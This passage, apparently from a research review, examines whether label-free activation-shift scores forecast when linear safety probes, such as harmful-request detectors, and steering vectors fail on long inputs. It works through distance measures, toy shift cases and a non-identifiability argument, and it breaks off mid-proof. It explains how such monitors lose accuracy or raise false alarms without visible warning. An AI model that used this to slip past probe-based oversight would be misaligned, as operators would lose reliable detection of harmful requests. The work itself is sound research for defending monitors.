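# Whether activation shift scores predict the failure of linear probes and steering vectors at long context

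## Probes, steering vectors and the prediction in question

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as a harmful request, from a language model's internal states. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that an operator adds to those states to push the model towards some behaviour. Researchers usually build both from short inputs, which take less compute to process, but operators may then run them on inputs a hundred times longer, where either tool can fail. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a linear probe trained on short prompts missed 13.69% of cyber-attack requests in short prompts and 99.13% of those in very long prompts.

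An activation shift score measures how far a model's activations on one set of inputs lie from its activations on a reference set, normally short inputs. Computing it requires no labels for the new inputs. If the score predicted failure well enough, an operator could learn that a probe or steering vector had stopped working before anyone assembled a labelled set of long examples. Whether any score does so has to be tested, and the answer may differ between kinds of failure.

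### Hidden states and long inputs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each one as a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The Qwen3 models in *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards shorter reasoning, have between 28 and 94 layers. A hidden state, or activation, is the vector for one token after a given layer, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens produces 10,000 hidden states at every layer. The representation that passes from layer to layer is commonly called the residual stream, the term used in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026).

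Tokens affect one another through attention. In each layer the model computes a query, a key and a value from every token's hidden state. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, write this as

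Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √D) V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and D is the dimension of each key. The hidden state of the word "bank" thus depends on the text before it. And because the weights must sum to one, every additional token takes some share of a fixed total. That is a reason to expect hidden states to move as inputs grow, but it leaves open whether they move in a direction that matters to any particular probe.

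The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model accepts at once. "Long context" can mean an input longer than any sequence in the model's training, or a long input within the trained range, and the causes of failure need not be the same. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an example from beyond the trained length. In models that make predictions from tables of data, the internal state moved steadily away from its value at the training length of 1,000 examples, and performance fell alongside. (The state there is a running summary of the whole sequence, not one token's vector.)

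However, trained length does not cleanly separate success from failure. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that two linear models, whose compute per token does not grow with input length, scored 100% on an easy retrieval test at 8,000 tokens after training on contexts of 4,000. On a harder recall test with prompts of at most 2,048 tokens, the best linear model trailed the stronger Transformer by about 3 points at every size. Most recent evidence on probes and steering concerns long inputs that are still within the model's input limit. Even Google DeepMind's long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, were under Gemini's limit of 1,040,000.

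### Linear probes

To build a linear probe, a researcher collects inputs with known labels, runs them through the model and stores the hidden states from one layer. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, started from 2,000 harmful prompts and 2,000 benign ones. Logistic regression then finds a weight vector w and a constant b for which the score

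s = w·h + b

comes out high on harmful prompts and low on benign ones, where h is the hidden state. Since a prompt has many hidden states and the operator needs one decision, some rule has to combine them. This is pooling. Shire and Kim average the hidden states over tokens before scoring, and the basic probe that Kramár and colleagues tested averages the per-token scores, which for a linear probe comes to the same thing.

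The probe flags every input that scores at or above a threshold T. Shire and Kim chose T so that the probe would flag at most 1% of a separate set of benign prompts. A frozen probe keeps the same w, b and T while the inputs change, as is normal in deployment. A refit probe is one that a researcher trains afresh on the new kind of input, in an experiment, to test whether the concept is still linearly readable there.

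A probe can fail because the hidden states no longer contain the information it was trained to detect, or because that information's relation to the probe's direction has changed. Comparing the probe with one trained on the new data can separate these explanations. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes that estimate whether a model's answer is correct did badly on types of task absent from their training, particularly where answers were long. Probes trained and tested on each type of task separately still did well, so the hidden states had kept the information about correctness, but its relation to the old probe's direction had changed.

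### Steering vectors and the attention cache

The same geometry permits intervention. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) traces linear probes back to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016 and notes that researchers have since used the directions that probes identify to steer models as well. The usual recipe for a steering vector starts from N pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, for example, pair one multiple-choice question with the answer that shows a trait and with the answer that does not. The vector is the mean difference between the hidden states:

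v = (1/N) Σ [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)].

To steer the model, the operator replaces h with h + αv at a chosen layer, where α sets the strength. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition computes the vector from a single pair and adds it at one token position, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the result at every position during generation.

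Whatever the method, v is a fixed average, whereas attention recomputes the effect of earlier text for each new question. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested the effect of this difference by storing the change that a sentence such as "My dog's name is Pepper" makes to the hidden states and adding it back in a later conversation. At most 15% of replies used the fact properly, compared with 96–98% when the sentence was in the prompt. General leanings, such as being vegetarian, transferred better, but only in a narrow range of steering strengths. So a vector can carry what holds across many contexts and not much else, and it does not adjust to the accumulated text in a long input.

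Steering one token can also affect later tokens through the attention cache, or key-value cache, where a model stores the keys and values of tokens it has already processed to avoid recomputing them. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes how the model fills this cache from the prompt, then appends a new key and value in each layer for every token it generates. A vector added at one layer changes the token's hidden states in all higher layers, and so the keys and values that the model computes there. These changed keys and values stay in the cache, where later tokens attend to them.

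Steering can affect a model's choices even after the operator has switched the steering off. In an experiment from *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026), a model wrote passages, without steering, about two places with meaningless labels. The researchers then reprocessed this fixed text and steered only the tokens about one of the places, towards a positive or a negative state. Although the visible words were identical, the model's later choice between the places shifted in proportion to the steering strength. The effect was robust in five of seven open-weight models.

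It is less clear how much such traces build up over a long text. Belitsky and colleagues argue that repeated injections can compound into "oversteering". *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. Over a 20-turn conversation with a persistent cache, the share of replies both fluent and on topic under standard mean-difference steering fell from 36% to 10% as the model fell into repetition loops. *VERS* adds the vector only at paragraph breaks. In a rerun of 789 steered answers, the cached edits changed 99.1% of later token probabilities by less than 20%. Sparser injection may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different models and target behaviours.

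### Four outcomes that can fail separately

A probe can fail at ranking examples or at classifying them with a given threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking without using a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The operating point describes classification and is the pair of false-positive and true-positive rates at the threshold in use.

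If benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. Adding 1 to every score, harmful and benign, leaves AUROC unchanged but raises the false-positive rate to about 9%. Shire and Kim observed the same pattern when they replaced the model under a frozen probe with an updated version. In the worst case the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. The true-positive rate can rise too. On one dataset it went from 39.6% to 79.1% when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, because the old threshold now flagged more of both the harmful and the benign inputs.

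The steering effect is the change in behaviour that the vector produces. Tan and colleagues measure it as steerability. They vary the vector's strength, record how strongly the model prefers the answer that shows the trait, and take the slope of the fitted line. A slope of zero means that the vector has no effect, and a negative slope means that it pushes the model away from the trait, as happened for almost half the inputs in several of their datasets. These failures occurred without long context, so any claim that a vector gets worse at long context has to compare it with the same vector's results on short inputs.

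The last measure is the model's own task accuracy, with or without steering. A vector can keep its effect on behaviour and still reduce accuracy, so *Steering Under Compression* (2026) measures the behavioural effect and the model's mathematical ability separately. The main vector in *VERS* suppresses paragraphs in which the model doubts its own working. In a test that steered at every paragraph break, it removed 99–100% of detected doubt from the first paragraph to the fiftieth. But on 128 competition problems, steering cut the smallest model's accuracy by 7.0 percentage points. The loss also depends on steering strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier results in which strengths of +1 and −1 lowered scores on a general knowledge test by only a couple of points, while large strengths made the text visibly worse.

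A probe can also succeed when the model answers wrongly. *When Context Changes* (2026) studied dialogues in which a value changes partway through and the model must give the current one. A linear probe on the final layer recovered the current value in 91.2% of dialogues for Qwen2.5-7B and 89.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Even when the models wrongly answered with the old value, the probe gave the current one an average probability above 80%. Information can therefore be readable in the hidden states without the model using it.

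### The claim under test

The prediction can be tested on a set of cases, each either a single input or a length bin (a group of inputs with similar token counts). Each case has a token count n, a shift score S and a drop D in one of the four outcomes relative to short inputs. An analyst uses some of the cases to fit two rules for predicting D, one from n alone and one from both n and S. The claim is that the rule with S makes smaller errors on the remaining cases. Each outcome needs a separate test and a suitable definition of D.

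| Outcome | A suitable drop D | Smallest useful case |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Fall in AUROC | Length bin |
| Operating point | Size of the change in the false-positive rate, up or down, or fall in the true-positive rate | Length bin |
| Steering effect | Fall in steerability | Single input |
| Task accuracy | Fall in the share of correct answers | Single input, scored right or wrong |

Ranking and error rates are measured over groups of prompts, so a study of probes with six length bins has six data points, however many prompts went into them. With so few points, any quantity that rises steadily with length will correlate with any failure that does the same. Token count n would also correlate and is trivial to compute, so S has to predict failure better than n does.

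Testing predictions on unused cases is just as important, as Shire and Kim show. They could account for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons, using only the mean and standard deviation of benign scores after the update. They call this an explanation, not a forecast, because the mean and standard deviation came from the same prompts whose false-positive rate they were reconstructing. To test forecasting, they estimated the rate from one set of benign prompts and checked it on another. This test flagged 91.8% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the rest.

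Detecting unusual inputs is easier than forecasting failure. When Shire and Kim ran a generic test for any difference between the old and new score distributions, it detected more of the damaged cases than their own check did, but it correctly passed only 54.3% of the undamaged ones, so an operator who relied on it would investigate almost half of the harmless changes. Similarly, in *Legible Failures* (2026), a frozen probe for spotting a model's mistakes still outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models tested, whether the inputs had new vocabulary, new distracting text or more interference. This comparison is relative, so the probe may have lost some accuracy, but it was still useful on the new inputs.

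## How activation shift is measured

There is no standard score for activation shift. Most candidates come from work on detecting unusual inputs to image classifiers and on comparing statistical samples, and they differ in two ways that matter for forecasting. The first is how much of the hidden state h they use. A whole-space score uses every coordinate, while a probe-direction score uses only the probe's output, s = w·h + b. The second is whether they score single prompts or groups. A per-input score gives each prompt its own number, and a per-population score compares two groups of prompts, such as a length bin and the reference set. Forecasting whether a particular answer will be wrong requires a per-input score. A forecast for a whole length bin can use either kind, because averaging the per-input scores gives one number for the bin.

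Each input contributes one vector h, which may be the hidden state of its last token or an average over its tokens. Let μ₀ and Σ₀ be the mean and covariance of these vectors for the reference inputs, μ₁ and Σ₁ the same quantities for the long inputs, and d the number of coordinates in h.

### Whole-space scores for a single input

The simplest score, the change in norm, is a hidden state's norm ‖h‖ (its geometric length) divided by the average norm in the reference set. It requires storing only that average, but it ignores direction. If every hidden state rotated by 90 degrees and kept its norm, the score would stay the same even though a frozen probe's output could change substantially.

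The Mahalanobis distance takes account of direction and of how much the reference data vary in each direction:

M²(h) = (h − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀).

If the reference states have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a one-unit shift is 0.1 standard deviations along the first axis and 10 along the second. The squared distance M² averages exactly d, the number of coordinates, over the data used to estimate μ₀ and Σ₀. An ordinary short prompt in a model with 4,096 coordinates therefore has an M² of about 4,096, not zero.

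Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, examined why this distance detects unfamiliar images well in some vision models and badly in others. The usual version computes a mean for each class of training image and one shared covariance, then takes the distance to the nearest mean. It assumes that each class follows a normal distribution with that covariance. In the models where detection was poor, activation norms varied far more than this assumption allows, and the distance depended largely on the norm. Images with larger norms therefore tended to be scored as less familiar, whether or not they were. Plain black images, for instance, could pass as familiar because they produced small activations.

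Their remedy is to replace each h with h/‖h‖ before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images that it also accepted. Normalisation reduced that share from 42.5% to 34.9% on average over 44 models, and it helped in all but three. The gains may differ in size in language models, but the confound follows from the algebra and applies to any hidden states whose norms vary widely. Normalising also discards the norm, which may be part of what changes at long context, so it makes sense to record the norm ratio alongside the normalised distance.

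### Whole-space scores for a group of inputs

Cosine drift compares the directions of the two means:

1 − μ₀·μ₁ / (‖μ₀‖ ‖μ₁‖).

The cosine distance between mean hidden states takes little compute, and an analyst can calculate it as easily for each round of a dialogue as for a length bin. It is unaffected by changes in scale or spread. It also understates movement when all hidden states share a large constant component. For example, if two means share a component of norm 100 and each also has its own component of norm 10, with all three components orthogonal, the distance is only 0.01. Subtracting a fixed baseline from both means reduces this problem, but the result then depends on the choice of baseline.

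Averaging Mahalanobis distances is another option. Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, did this to rank datasets of questions about images by their distance from a training set. The average mixes two effects, however. For squared distances it equals

tr(Σ₀⁻¹ Σ₁) + (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀),

where the first term measures spread and the second the movement of the mean. This matters at long context because averaging over more tokens usually makes inputs look more alike. Suppose that averaging halves the variance in each of 4,096 directions. The first term falls to 2,048, and the mean of the long inputs could then move 45 reference standard deviations along one direction before the average returned to its short-input value. An analyst who looked only at the average would see no shift at all. The two terms should therefore be reported separately.

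The Fréchet distance treats each group as a normal distribution and compares both the means and the covariances:

F² = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² + tr(Σ₀ + Σ₁ − 2(Σ₀^½ Σ₁ Σ₀^½)^½).

This score rises whether the spread grows or shrinks, unlike the average Mahalanobis distance. It is zero whenever the means and covariances match, even if the distributions differ in shape, for example in how often extreme values occur. It uses raw units, so the coordinates with the largest values dominate it.

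Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect differences in shape as well. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that is large when two vectors are similar:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from the reference set and y and y′ are independent draws from the long inputs. With the kernel x·y, this reduces to the squared distance between the means. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but the analyst has to choose the kernel's width, and a poor choice can make even a real difference hard to detect in a finite sample. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used the Fréchet distance and Kernel Inception Distance, a form of MMD with a polynomial kernel, to sort image datasets by their distance from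 a training set. Across three versions of the network that produced the vectors, both measures gave similar orderings, with rank correlations of at least 0.83.

Classifier accuracy is a more intuitive score. The analyst labels each hidden state "short" or "long", trains a classifier on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) presents this as a general way to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. If they do, no classifier can beat chance on held-out data except by luck. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two drawbacks: the data used for training cannot also be used for testing, and accuracy is a coarse statistic with little power to detect small differences.

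For long context, the more serious problem is probably that accuracy saturates. If two normal distributions with the same spread differ by δ standard deviations along one direction, the best possible accuracy at telling them apart, with equal groups, is Φ(δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 69% for δ = 1, 97.7% for δ = 4 and 99.997% for δ = 8. Once length is easy to recognise, accuracy stays near 100% however much further the states move, so it can't help predict any failures that come with the additional shift.

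Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) works differently, because it requires the same inputs on both sides. Row i of a matrix H might hold the hidden state for a question on its own, and row i of H′ the state for the same question after a long document. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA(H, H′) = ‖H′ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ ‖H′ᵀH′‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − CKA can serve as a shift score. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, point out that CKA stays at 1 if all states rotate together or grow by the same factor. A common rotation is exactly the kind of change that could ruin a frozen probe. Subtracting the column means also removes any constant displacement, so CKA cannot register the uniform change in scores that carries benign prompts over a threshold. Shire and Kim make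 the related point that CKA uses neither the probe nor its threshold.

Small samples also inflate CKA. Gahtan and colleagues found a CKA of 0.093 between unrelated random states with 10,000 inputs and 1,024 coordinates. This agrees with d/(N + d), the approximate CKA for unrelated, evenly spread states with N inputs and d coordinates. With 500 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, the formula gives 0.89, which could be mistaken for strong similarity. The bias should be smaller for real hidden states, which vary mostly along far fewer directions, but it still makes CKA values hard to compare between bins with different numbers of inputs.

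### Scores on the probe's output

Applying the probe reduces each input to one number, which makes groups much easier to compare. If the benign reference scores have mean m₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the benign long-input scores have m₁ and σ₁, two natural measures of shift are the standardised change in mean, (m₁ − m₀)/σ₀, and the ratio of standard deviations, σ₁/σ₀. Both follow from the means and covariances of the full activations, now computed on benign inputs only, since m₁ − m₀ = w·(μ₁ − μ₀) and σ₁² = wᵀΣ₁w. For a single input with probe score s, the corresponding measure is (s − m₀)/σ₀. The same measures can be applied to a steering vector v by using the projection v·h as the score.

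Shire and Kim combine the two measures with the probe's threshold T. Their check treats the benign scores as normally distributed and estimates by what factor the false-positive rate has changed:

G = [1 − Φ((T − m₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − m₀)/σ₀)].

The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the earlier example, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign inputs. If the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, the estimated false-positive rate rises to 6.4%. The higher mean alone would raise it to only 3.4%, so the check needs the standard deviation as well.

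The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance makes no assumption about shape. It is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions:

KS = maxₜ |F₁(t) − F₀(t)|,

where F(t) is the share of scores at or below t. The gap can occur anywhere, and most benign scores lie well below the threshold. If 5% of benign inputs move from just under the threshold to just over it, KS may be only 0.05, although the false-positive rate has risen from 1% to 6%. A much larger KS distance can come from changes in the middle of the distribution that never affect a decision.

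Some evidence suggests that reducing dimension with a trained model generally helps when measuring shift. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of detecting changes in datasets and got the best detection from statistical tests on data that a pre-trained classifier had reduced to fewer dimensions. A classifier trained to separate old data from new also helped them describe a shift and judge whether it was harmful. However, their results concern detection, not forecasting. A probe-direction score also has to be recomputed for every probe.

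Shire and Kim could rerun stored benign prompts through the new model because only the model had changed, but an operator who moves from short to long inputs has to find new inputs known to be benign. Unlabelled traffic is easier to obtain, but if its share of harmful requests rises, the average probe score will rise too, even when the probe is working correctly.

The table sorts the scores on the two axes. It leaves out Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) defines as a comparison of two probe directions rather than two sets of data.

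| Score | Space | Level | Needs | Does not register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio | Whole | Input | Average reference norm | Any change of direction |
| Mahalanobis distance | Whole | Input, or population if averaged | Mean and invertible covariance | Whether spread or mean has changed, once averaged |
| Mahalanobis++ | Whole | Input, or population if averaged | The same, from normalised states | Change in norm |
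| Cosine drift | Whole | Population | Two means | Change in scale or spread |
| Fréchet distance | Whole | Population | Two means and two covariances | Differences in shape alone |
| MMD | Whole | Population | Stored states and a kernel | Depends on the kernel |
| Short-or-long classifier | Whole | Population | Training and test data from both groups | Further movement once accuracy is near 100% |
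| Linear CKA | Whole | Population | The same inputs in both conditions | Common rotation, scaling or displacement |
| Mean and spread of probe scores | Probe direction | Population; standardised score for one input | The probe and reference scores | Movement at right angles to w |
| KS distance | Probe direction | Population | The probe and two samples of scores | Whether the change is near the threshold |

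### The first token

All the whole-space scores can be misleading in transformers because a few hidden states are enormous. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found very large values in a handful of fixed coordinates, mainly at the first token. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured the first token's norm at about 593 in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B and about 265 in those of Mistral-7B, roughly 14 times the typical norm of later tokens. The norm was identical across eight prompts because both models automatically place the same marker at the start of every input, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the marker's state cannot depend on the rest of the prompt.

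Averaging over tokens turns this constant into a spurious effect of length. If x₀ is the first token's state and m the average of the others, the average over n tokens is

h̄ = x₀/n + (1 − 1/n) m.

With a first-token norm of 593, the term x₀/n has norm 30 in a prompt of 20 tokens and 0.06 in one of 10,000. This drop is large compared with the norm of a typical later token, which is about 42, so the average moves a long way as the prompt grows, even if m stays the same. The size of this movement depends only on n, so it cannot improve a forecast that already uses token count.

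Whether to remove the first token depends on what the score is for. A probe that averages over every token receives w·x₀/n as part of its input, so its scores change with length. Leaving the first token out of the shift score but not out of the probe would hide a cause of failure. Shire and Kim averaged over all tokens in their first set of experiments, but only over the user's message for instruction-tuned models in the second set. The safest choice is to compute the score on the same tokens that the probe uses, and then again without the outliers to see how much of the score they account for.

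The study by Gahtan and colleagues shows how much such choices can matter. They computed linear CKA between the layers of each model, using averaged hidden states from 10,000 passages of web text, and condensed the results into a number they call effective depth, which is low when different layers contain similar states. They then calculated the percentage by which each model's effective depth falls below that of a theoretical model in which every layer adds an unrelated update. A negative gap means the model is above this reference. The table gives this gap for five of their sixteen models under the default method and under three controls.

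| Model | Largest ratio of first-token norm to other tokens | Default average | Second token only | Each token normalised, then averaged | Main direction of variation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 309.7 | +23.9% | +41.0% | +41.3% | +38.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 202.7 | +21.1% | +33.4% | +42.0% | +34.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11.0 | −17.0% | +41.6% | +34.4% | +31.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4 | +40.9% | +16.4% | +44.3% | +39.2% |
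| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | +41.2% | +34.5% | +41.1% | +36.4% |

Under the default method Gemma looks different from the other models, and normalising each token removes most of the difference. OLMo, whose first token is hardly larger than the rest, barely changes. The norm ratio alone does not predict how much normalising changes a reading, since Gemma's changed more than Llama's with a far smaller ratio. The control that uses only the second token is harder to interpret because it both removes the first token and replaces an average over the passage with a single position. That may be why it changed Qwen's reading so much. These comparisons are between layers of one model on ordinary passages, so they do not measure drift at long context, but the same distortion could affect a shift score built on the same averages.

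Dropping position zero does not always remove the outlier. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that in LLaMA2-7B the first full stop or line break can also carry very large values. According to *House of Cards* (2024), when Mistral-7B runs without its start marker, the outlier appears at the first full stop instead of the first token. Normalising every token limits the influence of all such outliers. Another option is to exclude any token whose norm is, say, ten times the median, wherever it occurs.

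### Layers, dominant directions and sample size

The measurement also depends on the layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the outliers to one layer, mainly to its feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, and reports that they grow to hundreds or even thousands of times the level of other tokens. Ruscio and colleagues' measurements in Llama-3.2-3B show the same sudden growth. The first token's norm is about 20 after the first layer, 594 by layer 5, almost constant until layer 20 and 248 at the end. Later tokens probably grow with depth while the first stays constant, which would explain why Gahtan and colleagues found a ratio above 200 at layer 2 of Mistral-7B where Ruscio and colleagues give about 14. Scores from layer 2 and layer 20 therefore need different scales and alarm levels. For a probe, the relevant layer is the one it was trained on.

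Even without outliers, hidden states vary mostly along a few directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports an effective dimension below 100 in a space of 8,192 coordinates. Cosine drift and the Fréchet distance respond mainly to the few directions with large values. The Mahalanobis distance instead divides by the variance, so it gives thousands of nearly constant directions the same weight as the few that vary most. Small errors in estimating the variance of the nearly constant directions then become large errors in the distance.

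A covariance estimated from N inputs has rank at most N − 1, so 2,000 short prompts cannot give an invertible covariance in 4,096 dimensions. Even with 10,000 prompts, the estimate is biased. For normally distributed data, new short prompts from the same source would have an average squared distance about 1.7 times that of the prompts used to estimate the covariance. Comparing long inputs with those original prompts would therefore show a shift even if there was none. To avoid this, the baseline should come from short prompts not used in the estimate.

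Two common remedies are to add a small constant to every variance and to keep only the leading directions of variation. Keeping only the leading directions can discard the probe's direction if the concept accounts for little of the total variance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that keeping only the leading directions of the whole training set improved most detectors in one family of image models, while another family did better with separate directions for each predicted class. They also found that the best detector depended on the geometry of the model's final layer. A single score computed over the whole activation space is therefore unlikely to suit every language model and layer.

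### Matching the reference set

A shift score measures every difference between two sets of inputs, and length is rarely the only one. If the short set contained chat questions and the long set contained contracts, code or transcripts, the score would also reflect differences in topic, format and writing style. A high score would then be little evidence of how length affects a probe. The score also depends on the reference set. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier classed the same collection of house-number photographs as moderately distant from one family of training sets and far from another.

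Token position also needs to be matched. Most current models encode the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions, but Ruscio and colleagues still found traces of absolute position. One source is that early tokens divide their attention among fewer tokens than later ones do. The researchers measured how much of the variation in attention scores was explained by absolute position, beyond what the distance between tokens explained. In Llama-3.2-3B, this value was 0.296 for the first five positions and 0.003 for positions 200 to 255. In a smaller Llama model, the overall effect was similar for random tokens and natural text, so it does not come from content.

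This suggests that leaving out the first few dozen tokens would remove most of the difference, at least at the lengths in their experiments, which were at most 768 tokens. The same may not hold for positions in the tens of thousands. An analyst also can't simply subtract position from the hidden states. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the single direction that best predicted position, the effect fell by only 3%, compared with 17% when they disabled a random set of attention heads.

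One way to match content is to present the same question alone and after unrelated text of several lengths, then compare the hidden states of the question's tokens. Because the question's wording is identical, any shift comes from the text before it. Using filler on several topics would show whether the shift depends on the filler's length or its topic. Another way is to compare whole documents with their opening sections. This keeps topic and format similar, but if a document's harmful passage comes near the end, the opening section doesn't contain the concept and its correct label changes.

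Small formatting differences can undermine a comparison even when the prompts are carefully matched. Shire and Kim kept their prompts fixed, but in three model pairs in their second set of experiments, the update also changed the text around the prompt, for example by adding a default system message. They do not separate the effect of this added text from the effect of the rest of the update. The same problem can arise in long-context tests if long documents come with extra instructions or section headings that the short prompts lack. Computing the score separately for each part of the input, as Huang and colleagues did for questions and images, can help locate the source of a shift.

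Two further comparisons help the analyst interpret the score. The score between two random halves of the short set shows how much shift comes from sampling alone, and the score between short prompts on different topics shows how much comes from subject matter. If long documents score no higher than short prompts on a new topic, the analyst has no reason to attribute the shift to length.

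## What a shift score can imply about a linear probe

Suppose an analyst has matched the reference set carefully and found that long inputs do produce different hidden states. A probe may still work, depending on how the states moved relative to its direction and whether harmful and benign inputs moved together. A two-coordinate example shows that the size of a shift reveals little about either.

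### One probe, four shifts

Suppose the benign inputs in the reference set follow a normal distribution centred at (0, 0) and the harmful ones a normal distribution centred at (2, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Half of all inputs are harmful. The probe uses the first coordinate as its score and flags any input that scores at least 2.326. It flags 1% of benign inputs and 37.2% of harmful ones, and its AUROC is 0.921.

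In case A, every hidden state of a long input moves by (0, 3). This shift is large enough that a classifier could tell long inputs from short ones with 93% accuracy. But the probe gives the second coordinate zero weight, so its scores do not change.

In case B, every state moves by (1, 0), a third of the distance. AUROC does not change, but the false-positive rate rises to 9.2% and the true-positive rate to 75.0%. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the mix of inputs. With equal numbers of harmful and benign inputs, accuracy rises from 68.1% to 82.9%, but an operator who sees few harmful requests would mainly notice nine times as many false alarms. A move of (−1, 0) gives the same Fréchet and Mahalanobis distances but has the opposite effect, with the probe flagging only 0.04% of benign inputs and 9.2% of harmful ones.

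In case C, the benign inputs move to (1, −1) and the harmful ones to (1, 1). The overall mean is still (1, 0), so cosine drift is zero. But both classes now have the same distribution of probe scores, so AUROC falls to 0.5. The covariance does change, because the variance of all inputs together falls from 2 to 1 along the first axis and rises from 1 to 2 along the second. The activations also still separate the classes, and a probe refit to use the second coordinate would have an AUROC of 0.921.

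In case D, the classes swap places, so benign inputs are centred at (2, 0) and harmful ones at (0, 0). The unlabelled data have the same distribution as before, so every score that compares the populations before and after the swap is zero apart from sampling noise. The probe's AUROC, however, is 0.079. Linear CKA uses paired inputs, but it would also show no change if the swap were a mirror reflection.

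| Case | Squared Fréchet distance | Average squared Mahalanobis distance | AUROC | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 2 | 0.921 | 1.0% | 37.2% |
| A | 9 | 11 | 0.921 | 1.0% | 37.2% |
| B | 1 | 2.5 | 0.921 | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| C | 0.34 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0.079 | 37.2% | 1.0% |

The Fréchet distance gets smaller as the ranking gets worse. The average Mahalanobis distance is the same in B, where the ranking is unharmed, and in C, where the ranking is no better than chance. These cases are extreme by design, so they show which outcomes are possible for a given score, but not how often each kind of shift occurs.

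Scores along the probe's direction work better, but they also have gaps. The mean and spread of the unlabelled probe scores correctly stay the same in A, and one or the other changes in B and C. If the analyst also has long inputs known to be benign, as the check by Shire and Kim requires, the analyst can also detect D, because the false-positive rate on those inputs is 37.2%. Benign inputs alone cannot distinguish B from C, because their scores have the same distribution in both cases, even though the probe catches 75.0% of harmful inputs in one and 9.2% in the other.

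The backwards ranking in Case D can also happen with real examples. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* includes a probe trained on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, where a true statement counted as the lie. On ordinary true and false statements, its AUROC was about 0.28. The researchers inverted the meaning of the labels on purpose, but similar reversals can also arise during a conversation.

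### Why no label-free score can guarantee a forecast

An analyst who forecasts a probe's AUROC on long inputs without labels for them has only the labelled short inputs and the unlabelled long ones. These data are the same in case D as when nothing has changed, so any method must return the same forecast for both. The true AUROC is 0.079 in case D and 0.921 when nothing has changed.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this limit for accuracy. Without further assumptions, accuracy on new data can be identified if and only if the available data determine a unique p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x, for the new inputs. Anyone who knows p(y|x) can calculate the accuracy of any classifier. Conversely, suppose that two different versions of p(y|x) both fit the available data.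 Build a classifier that answers 0 wherever the first version gives label 1 a higher probability than the second does, and 1 wherever it gives a lower one. This classifier has a higher error rate under the first version than under the second, and the available data don't determine which version is true, so they don't determine the classifier's accuracy.

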